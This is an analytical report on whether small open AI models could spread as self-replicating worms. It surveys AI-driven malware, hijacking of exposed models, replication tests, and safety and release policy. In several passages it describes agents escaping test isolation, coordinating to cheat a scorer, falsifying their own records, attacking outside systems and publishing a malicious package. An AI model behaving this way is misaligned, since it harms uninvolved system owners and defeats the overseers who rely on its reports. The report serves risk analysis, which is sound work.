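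Malware since then hasn't clearly become more dependent on AI. Tom's Hardware's *New AI-driven Windows malware feeds stolen data to Claude* describes a program that uses a model to rank its victims' assets by value. If one model refuses, the program can try another or skip the AI step.

### Intrusions that people start and agents carry out

AI agents have done much more of the work in attacks that a person directs. Recorded Future ranks AI malware on five levels, from experiments up to campaigns that run from start to finish without human oversight. It found no verified case at the top level and one disputed case at the level below. Anthropic disclosed that case in 2025, saying Chinese state hackers had used its Claude Code agent for many steps of a spying campaign. Critics pointed out that people still did about 10% of the work. Automating the rest saves a spy agency a lot of labor, but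 a worm would stop at the first step that needed a person.

In May 2026 Sysdig, a cloud security company, observed an attack in which a language model agent took over after the break-in. The attacker got into a data-analysis program that was open to the Internet and took passwords from it. The agent used these to reach a second server and copied an entire database in under two minutes. This is good evidence that agents can move between real machines once they are inside, which matters because many of Palisade's runs failed after the break-in. However, the agent was stealing data and did not install a model.

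Two months later, *Russian hacker turns Gemini CLI into a hacking agent, creates small-scale botnet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a hacker had used Google's command-line agent to build a small network of hijacked machines, after telling it that he was an authorised security tester. This was an ordinary botnet that a person had built with an AI tool. Gemini's weights are not public, so the machines couldn't have run copies of the agent that captured them.

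Google also found a criminal group that had probably used a model to discover a previously unknown software flaw and turn it into an attack. The group planned to use the attack on many targets at once, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering the flaw. An attack that worked against a widely used program would remove one of the main obstacles to a fast worm. But this one only got past the second login check, so the attacker still needed a valid password for each target.

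Criminals seem to prefer closed models for this work. Cisco researchers studied chat logs and coding sessions that hackers had accidentally exposed online, and Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that most of the models in them were closed. The sample probably exaggerates the preference, since it included logs from Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, whose users are by definition using those companies' products. Still, the preference may explain why nobody has found a worm with its own model, since a criminal who can get past a strong model's refusals has little use for a weaker one that takes up 27 gigabytes.

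This reason would be weaker if AI companies got better at blocking criminals. Google's report describes a trade in anonymous access to the companies' best models, in which automated sign-ups replace each account that a company closes. If criminals had to replace more accounts, a model that nobody can withdraw would become more attractive to them.

### Stealing a model that is already running

Criminals also use open models that are already installed on other people's computers, so they don't have to copy anything. Some owners of GPU servers install an open model and accidentally leave it accessible from the Internet. Anyone who finds the server can then send the model questions and use the server's computing power for free. Security researchers call the theft of access to AI models "LLMjacking".

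On 12 June 2026, Sysdig saw an attacker use such a server as the reasoning part of an automated hacking tool. The server used Ollama, free software for running models on one's own hardware. The tool sent the model questions in order to scan a target, match the target to known flaws, write attacks and try to break in. So before Anthropic published its experiments with TV boxes, a model was helping to attack other computers without its owner's agreement. But the attacker had set up the tool, and the model stayed where its owner had put it.

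In October 2026 the security company Symantec reported a more ambitious version, in which an agent looks for exposed models and takes them over. Poireault's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) describes it as designed to run a complete attack without human intervention. Markovic's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) adds that it uses the models to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency. 商傳媒, a Taiwanese business news service, reports in *惡意AI代理啟動「天網模式」 鎖定外洩大型語言模型發動資安攻擊* (2026) that the agent's instructions allow it up to 100,000 steps without supervision, and that each successful break-in is supposed to provide the resources for the next. The campaign was still active in late October.

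This is the closest real event to the program in question. It skips the steps that Palisade's agents found hard, because using an exposed model requires no break-in, long file transfer or installation. In the chain of conditions, $p_{\text{break in}}$ and $p_{\text{start}}$ are both close to 1, and the hard part becomes finding enough exposed servers. If every hijacked model then searched for the next one, the result would resemble a worm, even though no model weights had been copied between computers.

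商傳媒 gives no evidence that this has happened. The article describes the agent's design and says that it recruits further AI systems into a botnet, but doesn't say how many it has taken over or whether one hijacked model has ever led to another without the operators' help. It reports that a decoy server run by Symantec received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. If there were at least 20,000 addresses, each sent about six requests or fewer on average. That looks more like brief visits from many scanners than a long attack by one agent, and a decoy attracts all kinds of visitors. The requests show that exposed models get a lot of attention, but they don't show how far the agent has spread.

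The agent's operators also rely on server owners failing to set a password. If an owner sets one, the operators lose access to the model, whereas a worm that carried its own model could reinstall it on another computer.

| Case | What the model did | Who owned the computer it ran on | Use in real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptLock | Examined files, wrote ransom notes | Researchers | None, a prototype |
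| PROMPTFLUX | Rewrote the program's code | Google | Experimental |
| LameHug | Wrote commands for collecting files | The hosting company | Yes, probably by a state |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | Chose each next action | Up to four AI companies | Unconfirmed |
| Attack tool of June 2026 | Planned attacks on other computers | The owner of an exposed server | Yes |
| Symantec's agent | Stole passwords, recruited more AI systems | Owners of exposed models | Yes |

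The model ran on computing power stolen from its owner in only the last two cases, and in both the owner had installed the model. Palisade's agents put a working model on a new host in the laboratory, but no case in the table includes an agent doing this.

### The Hugging Face attack

In 2026, agents also broke into outside systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The largest incident began at OpenAI on 8 July. The company was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string. The agents were based on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible because the flaw couldn't be used in the way the task required.

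According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but some then found that they could leave messages in a system that OpenAI used to supply them with software. About 1,200 agents joined this improvised message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files within days. Many were looking for a way to cheat the automatic scorer. On 11 July they began to attack Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which wound down on 12 July after many of the agents' runs had ended.

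Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI to establish this. They mainly investigated the agents' behaviour, not the damage at Hugging Face. They had about 1,300 full transcripts and needed help reading them from other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

Some of that behaviour would be useful to a self-replicating program. Agents shared what they had learned, assigned one another work, and sometimes risked failing their own task to get information for the group. One agent took over as organiser from the agent that had started the board, and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions. METR found successful falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined, all on a small scale.

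However, the agents on the board were ones OpenAI had launched for the test. The group grew because more of them found the board, not because they copied themselves. They also ran on OpenAI's hardware, and activity fell as their runs ended, whereas a worm's copies would have no set end date.

### What Anthropic found in its records

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it thought a Claude model might have reached the Internet. In August it found a fourth incident among transcripts the first search had missed. All four happened during tests run by the same outside partner, which had told Claude it was in a simulation without Internet access, although the connection was open.

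Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because its name was similar to the fictional target's, then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into other people's accounts and stopped when it realised that they were real. An early version of Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems after being unable to abandon its task.

Anthropic considers the incident with Claude Mythos 5 the most worrying. The model needed to buy a phone number to register for an email address, so it tried to use payment accounts and to find cryptocurrency. It later published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site that most Python software comes from, and 15 systems installed it. Mythos 5 then used login details from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

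These are parts of METR's 2023 definition of autonomous replication, which includes obtaining money and changing strategy after a failure. Code that an AI had written also ended up on 15 strangers' machines, but it was ordinary software and didn't contain the model, whose weights stayed with Anthropic. Every incident involved one Claude working alone on its assigned task, and Anthropic found no sign that any of them had tried to hide its actions.

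Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It could do this because the models had run on its own systems. Even so, the fourth incident, in January 2026, went undetected for about seven months. Nobody could search this way for an open model, because its users keep their own records or none at all.

Others besides OpenAI and Anthropic have reported incidents. According to Red Sky Alliance, a security organisation, Meta admitted in the same summer that its models had reached outside systems without consent. AISI described test agents that invented identities and tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that in September volunteers found likely posts by AI agents on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Much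 of this is unconfirmed, and posting on a website doesn't mean an agent has a copy of itself running there.

All the models in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents were large or belonged to a company's leading series, and they had far more computing power than a hijacked PC offers. Anthropic's runs took about ten to 34 hours of active work. The incidents are therefore poor evidence that a 27B model could do the same, particularly since the small models in the CyberGym study failed most of the harder tasks. The incidents are better evidence that an agent doesn't need a wish to survive to break into strangers' systems. These agents did so because it seemed to help with a task, and a small model could in principle go wrong for the same reason.

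### Do models copy themselves without being told?

None of these incidents is a known case of an agent copying its own model unasked. The evidence from laboratory tests is mixed. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang et al., 2025) tested 21 models on realistic jobs, such as adjusting a service to changing traffic, under pressures such as a threat of termination. More than half of the models showed a strong tendency to replicate more than they should. But AISI has reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own evaluations.

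The two results are compatible because they concern different behaviour. Starting extra copies of a service is a normal way to handle more traffic, so an agent can start too many without breaking any rule about where it may run. That is a problem for a company that pays for the computers, but it is much less serious than an agent breaking into a stranger's server and installing itself there. I would not read the "more than half" as a measure of how often agents do that.

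AISI's result has limits too, since an absence of attempts in a test only puts a ceiling on how common they are. Suppose a laboratory sees none in 1,000 independent runs (an invented number). The true rate $p$ could still be as high as

$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.3\%$$

at the usual 95% level of confidence. If people ran a million similar agents, that ceiling would allow about 3,000 attempts. Few of them would get anywhere if the agents were bad at break-ins, but the calculation shows why a clean test result can't rule out rare behaviour.

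How agents behave also depends heavily on their circumstances. Irregular's *Emergent cyber behavior when AI agents become offensive threat actors* identifies conditions that seem to lead agents into unrequested attacks, including obstacles in the environment and feedback between several agents. The Hugging Face attack had both. About 58% of the agents on the message board joined in, but the board's members were only a small minority of all the agents OpenAI started. In Anthropic's simulated repeat of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. A model has no single propensity that one test could measure, and it may behave very differently as an office assistant than in a hacking test it can't pass.

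For a worm that somebody releases on purpose, most of this uncertainty drops out. Let $N$ be the number of agents in use, $p_{\text{try}}$ the chance that one of them tries to spread, and $s$ the chance that its attempt produces a copy that can continue. The expected number of outbreaks that get past their first host is then

$$N \times p_{\text{try}} \times s$$

if each agent tries at most once. For accidents, $p_{\text{try}}$ may be tiny and nobody knows its value. A criminal needs only one agent, and a prompt that tells it to spread brings $p_{\text{try}}$ close to 1.

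The model's own inclinations would still matter if it refused, but the person who releases the worm can remove its refusals first. That person's motive is also easier to explain than an AI's. The operators of Symantec's agent, for example, were already using other people's models to mine cryptocurrency.

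## How capable must a small model be, and how soon could one get there?

Somebody who wants to release a worm still needs a model that is good enough, and there are two bars it might have to clear. The lower bar is a simplified end-to-end test in which the model must get into a prepared, undefended machine and install a working copy there. In stricter versions, the copy must then do the same. A model clears this bar with a fair success rate $s$ on easy targets. The higher bar is keeping a population going on unfamiliar hosts, which the model must find for itself and whose owners may remove it. A model clears this bar only if its reproduction number $R$ stays above 1 on real computers.

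### The lower bar

A small model has already passed one version of the lower bar. In the test that Air and colleagues published in May 2026, Qwen3.6-27B made a working copy of itself in a third of its runs. But five months later, Zhou and Freeman reported that models of up to 30B parameters still made mistakes when combining the steps, and that only GLM-5.2 and stronger models could finish.

These results are compatible because the tests differed. Palisade named a single target with a suitable GPU, whereas Anthropic's agents had to find seven machines that imitated cheap devices. The small models that failed Anthropic's test probably had trouble keeping a long job in order. Lack of hacking skill wasn't the cause, because Anthropic had removed most of the break-in.

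Both tests suggest that the lower bar is somewhere near the level of last winter's best closed models. CAISI (2026), an assessment by AISI's American counterpart, found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025). In Palisade's test, GPT-5.1 (November 2025) made no copies in 85 runs and GPT-5.4 (March 2026) made 12 in 36, so OpenAI's models passed that version of the bar between those two releases. The November version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had already made six copies in 37 runs.

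### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026. According to Nolan, they tracked how quickly small, freely available models had improved and estimated when one would catch up. The forecast holds only "if small models improve at their historical rate", and the summary of the work gives no range of dates. They say only that small self-replicating models "may be possible soon after".

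The tenfold yearly fall in model size that Puri measured on general tests offers a rough check. If a level of skill needs $N$ billion parameters today and the same trend applies, it will fit into 30 billion after

$$t = 12 \times \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{N}{30}\right) \text{ months}$$

GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and has more than 130 billion parameters. With $N$ at 130, the wait is 7.6 months and ends in early 2027. With $N$ at 300, it is a year and ends in mid-2027. Anthropic's date is therefore somewhat early by this measure.

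The check has weaknesses in both directions. GLM-5.2 may be larger than this task required, and if so the true wait is shorter. Puri's data come from tests of general knowledge and reasoning, which are rather different from a worm's work and on which no model had scored above 52%. A small model that matched GLM-5.2 a few months late would fit the evidence about as well as one that matched it on time.

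Zhou and Freeman's results date from 12 October, so they can't show whether a small model released since then has already caught up. A high score on another benchmark wouldn't settle that. The forecast is unconfirmed until someone publishes a newer small model's result on the same test.

### How far behind are open models?

If the forecast is right, small models are about six months behind GLM-5.2, which in turn lags behind the best closed models. Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones vary a good deal with the test. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a general capability index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* and Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) both use the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks, eight of them with unpublished questions. AISI and Epoch AI have also measured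 the lag in hacking skill alone.

| Measure | Lag of the best open models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, June 2026 | 2 to 3.5 months | *How far behind is open-source AI?* |
| Artificial Analysis index, December 2026 | about 3 months | Raschka |
| Epoch AI's general index, from January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Benchmarks with public questions | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
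| Hacking tests, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking tests, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Benchmarks with private questions | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The lag seems to be longer in hacking than in general ability, and longest on benchmarks whose questions are kept private. Developers can tune a model to public questions, or train on them by accident, so private benchmarks are probably the better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work. The measured lag also varies by test, even for a single model. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, where it matched GPT-5.4, but about six months behind by CAISI's assessment.

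The estimated gap also varies over time. On the Artificial Analysis index, it was widest in December 2024, at nearly ten months, with the Chinese model DeepSeek V3. On the 17 benchmarks, it was narrowest a month later, when the same company released DeepSeek R1. Because one release can change the gap this much, it is a poor basis for predicting a precise date.

All of these figures are for the largest open models. Anthropic's forecast implies that small models are another six months behind. Adding that to AISI's four to seven months for hacking puts small models roughly 10 to 13 months behind the best closed ones.

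### Why a general lag may not carry over

A worm has to get a long series of actions right, whereas most benchmark questions have one answer each. Suppose that one model takes the correct action 99% of the time and another 97% (invented figures). On single questions they are two points apart. If a job takes 100 actions and any mistake ruins it, their success rates are

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.97^{100} \approx 5\%$$

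Real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, so the true gap would be smaller. But a model that scores only slightly lower on a general test can still be several times less likely to finish a long job.

For the same reason, models can suddenly get much better at long jobs. Claude's success rate in Palisade's test went from 16% to 81% between two versions released three months apart. Scores on separate steps could rise smoothly for a year while the success rate for the whole chain stayed near zero and then shot up. This makes Anthropic's forecast less certain in both directions.

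There is some evidence that the lag can be shorter than general scores suggest. Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4 in Palisade's test at most two months after GPT-5.4 came out. The tie overstates Qwen's ability because its job was easier, but a model a year behind would probably have done much worse. Perhaps both models were good enough for such easy targets, and the difference would show on harder ones.

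### The higher bar

No published test has shown a model of any size clearing the higher bar, so we don't know what level of skill a small model would need to reach. Guan and colleagues' worm came closest, but it ran on a network without active defences and used GPUs that the researchers supplied.

Large and small models face different obstacles to replicating themselves. Jeff Watkins, one of the specialists Live Science interviewed, said that a model as powerful as Claude Mythos couldn't feasibly replicate at present because of the resources it needs. That objection weakens as smaller models improve. A 27B model can run on far more machines, and its main limitation is that it lacks the skill to break into enough of them.

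GPT-6 Astra, a closed model announced in September 2026, succeeded in all of Irregular's simulated network attacks but never against fully hardened targets. If small models are about a year behind, one with similar skill might appear around autumn 2027, though it would presumably fail against hardened targets too.

However, a worm can leave well-defended computers alone and spread among neglected ones. For its population to grow, a model that succeeds in 10% of its attempts must make more than ten attempts per copy, and one that succeeds in 1% must make more than a hundred. The weaker model might get that many where owners take months to notice anything, but even the stronger one might not get ten where they notice within a day. The skill required depends on how well people look after their computers. Nobody has measured that for computers with GPUs, and any date for when small models will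 reach the higher bar would be a guess.

### What safety frameworks do about replication

Anthropic and OpenAI have both reduced the role of replication in their safety policies, as Air and colleagues recount. Anthropic removed it in two steps from the capability thresholds that require its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, in versions 2.0 (2024) and 3.0 (2026) of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the second version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI moved replication from a tracked category to a research category, which can't delay a release.

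That change is easier to defend for closed models, which would have to steal their own weights before they could spread, than for open ones. In the same year that Anthropic dropped the threshold, its researchers warned that small open models were months away from replicating. Anthropic's policy covers only its own models, which were unlikely to spread this way. Most publishers of models that could spread this way aren't bound by any equivalent threshold.

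Self-replication remains a risk area in China's best-known framework, which Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, developed together. The framework sets "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report that applies it, tested 20 models for self-replication as one of seven risk areas. The 2026 version covers only five areas, including self-replication.

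The 2025 tests, like those in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, had agents run a service under changing load and counted unneeded copies. The worst results came from moderately capable models with weak safety limits, above all Alibaba's Qwen and Qwen3 series, rather than from the strongest models. In one case from the 2026 report, an agent under threat of termination tried to add copies of its service, then deployed a separate new service when an outside process kept removing them. These tests measure how readily agents make copies, not whether they can break into computers.

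Tse and colleagues' separate framework for open models is less clear about replication. Its list of risks omits loss of control, but it adopts the main framework's red lines, which include loss of control. A model that crossed one of those lines would still have its release suspended.

The European Union's AI Act mostly sorts models by how much computation went into training them. Above $10^{25}$ operations, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and the safety part of the EU's code of practice is for models with that status. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. A 27B model would reach the threshold only if

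$$6 \times 27 \times 10^{9} \times D > 10^{25} \quad\Rightarrow\quad D > 62 \text{ trillion tokens}$$

where $D$ is the amount of training text. The European Commission can also designate models below the line, but a small model could easily be good at hacking and stay under it.

Puri argues that rules based on computing power miss small models in general, and that regulators can't fix this just by lowering the thresholds. Ordinary work such as predicting protein structures or transcribing customer service calls needed more computing power than any of the crimes Puri simulated, so a limit low enough to stop the crimes would also stop that work.

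Tse and colleagues' framework has a similar gap. It recommends the strictest checks for open models that surpass the best closed models, and only simplified tests and self-regulation for those well below that level. This suits dangers that grow with a model's overall ability, but some of a worm's danger comes from its model being small, because a smaller model can run on more hosts and people can alter it on a single machine. Modifying the largest open models takes substantial computing power, so Tse and colleagues think their misuse is limited mainly to well-resourced groups.

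### Should replication decide whether weights are released?

The best reason to test for replication before release is that the developer can't recall the weights or force an update on existing copies afterwards. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, and that developers should judge it by the most a skilled group could get it to do after modifying it. A developer that discovers a red-line ability after release can only ask others to build defences.

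Risk can also build up over a series of releases that each look acceptable. Suppose the best public model gives a worm an $R$ of 0.7, and each new release raises that by 10% (both invented figures). The first three releases bring it to 0.77, 0.85 and 0.93, and an outbreak still dies out. The fourth brings it to 1.02, and the population can grow. Someone who compared each model only with its predecessor would find the fourth no worse than the first three.

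The argument over GLM-5.3, which Z.AI released in September 2026, shows how little the two sides agree on what a careful release is. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis by Anthropic (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers judged GLM-5.3 strong at building complete attacks, as Claude Mythos Preview had been five months earlier, and concluded that releasing GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious hackers could do.

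Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, cite the same release as a good example. Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners first, then offered wider access through its own service, and released the weights only after the safety evaluations. Both accounts can be accurate, because a staged release controls who gets the model early but doesn't change which requests the model will refuse later. Each side also has a commercial interest, since Anthropic and Z.AI compete. Z.AI's safeguards had been weak before this release, too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation by SaferAI, a non-profit.

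Better refusals would do little against a worm, because its author could remove them. Tse and colleagues put more hope in filtering dangerous material out of the training data, since further training restores that knowledge much less easily. But filtering can't stop a model from using information it receives while running. The Toronto worm attacked new flaws using descriptions that the researchers gave it. Much of replication is also ordinary system administration, such as moving files and starting programs, and a developer could hardly remove those skills from a model meant for programmers.

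People who oppose holding models back argue that defenders would lose useful tools. A security team can study an open model, adapt it and run it on its own computers to look for flaws or respond to an attack, without sending sensitive data to another company or worrying that the company will cut off its access. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too. Open models are also useful for languages and specialised jobs that the big companies neglect, and some safety research, including Palisade's experiment, needs direct access to the weights.

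Anthropic argues that defenders can benefit without an open release. It gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted partners, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had anything similar. But the company chooses those partners, and the organisations with the most neglected computers are unlikely to be among them. An open model may be the only capable one those organisations can use on their own terms.

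Another argument against a ban is that it may come too late to matter. Qwen3.6-27B is already public, so attackers would lose nothing if a developer withheld a new model of the same ability. Tse and colleagues call the risk that a release adds its marginal risk, and think it is minimal when a model only repeats what people can already get cheaply. For a worm, the marginal risk would be concentrated in the releases that push $R$ from below 1 to above it. But nobody knows what $R$ a worm would have with today's public models, so a developer can't tell whether its next release would cross that threshold.

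That uncertainty is the main reason replication is a poor sole criterion at the moment. A rule based on the lower bar would have blocked a 27B model that succeeds in a third of its attempts on unprotected targets, which seems too strict given the model's other uses. No test exists yet for the higher bar. Until one does, a good score on the lower bar is better treated as a reason for a staged release and harder tests than as grounds for a ban.

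Small open models lag behind the best closed ones, which could make those harder tests more useful. Air and colleagues ran closed models through their experiment partly to estimate what open models would later be able to do. Researchers could do the same on a defended network, using the best closed models to direct the attacks and install a 27B model. If even those closed models couldn't keep a population going, developers of small open models would probably have about a year before their own models reached that level. If they could, there would be the same year to fix the computers they had broken into.
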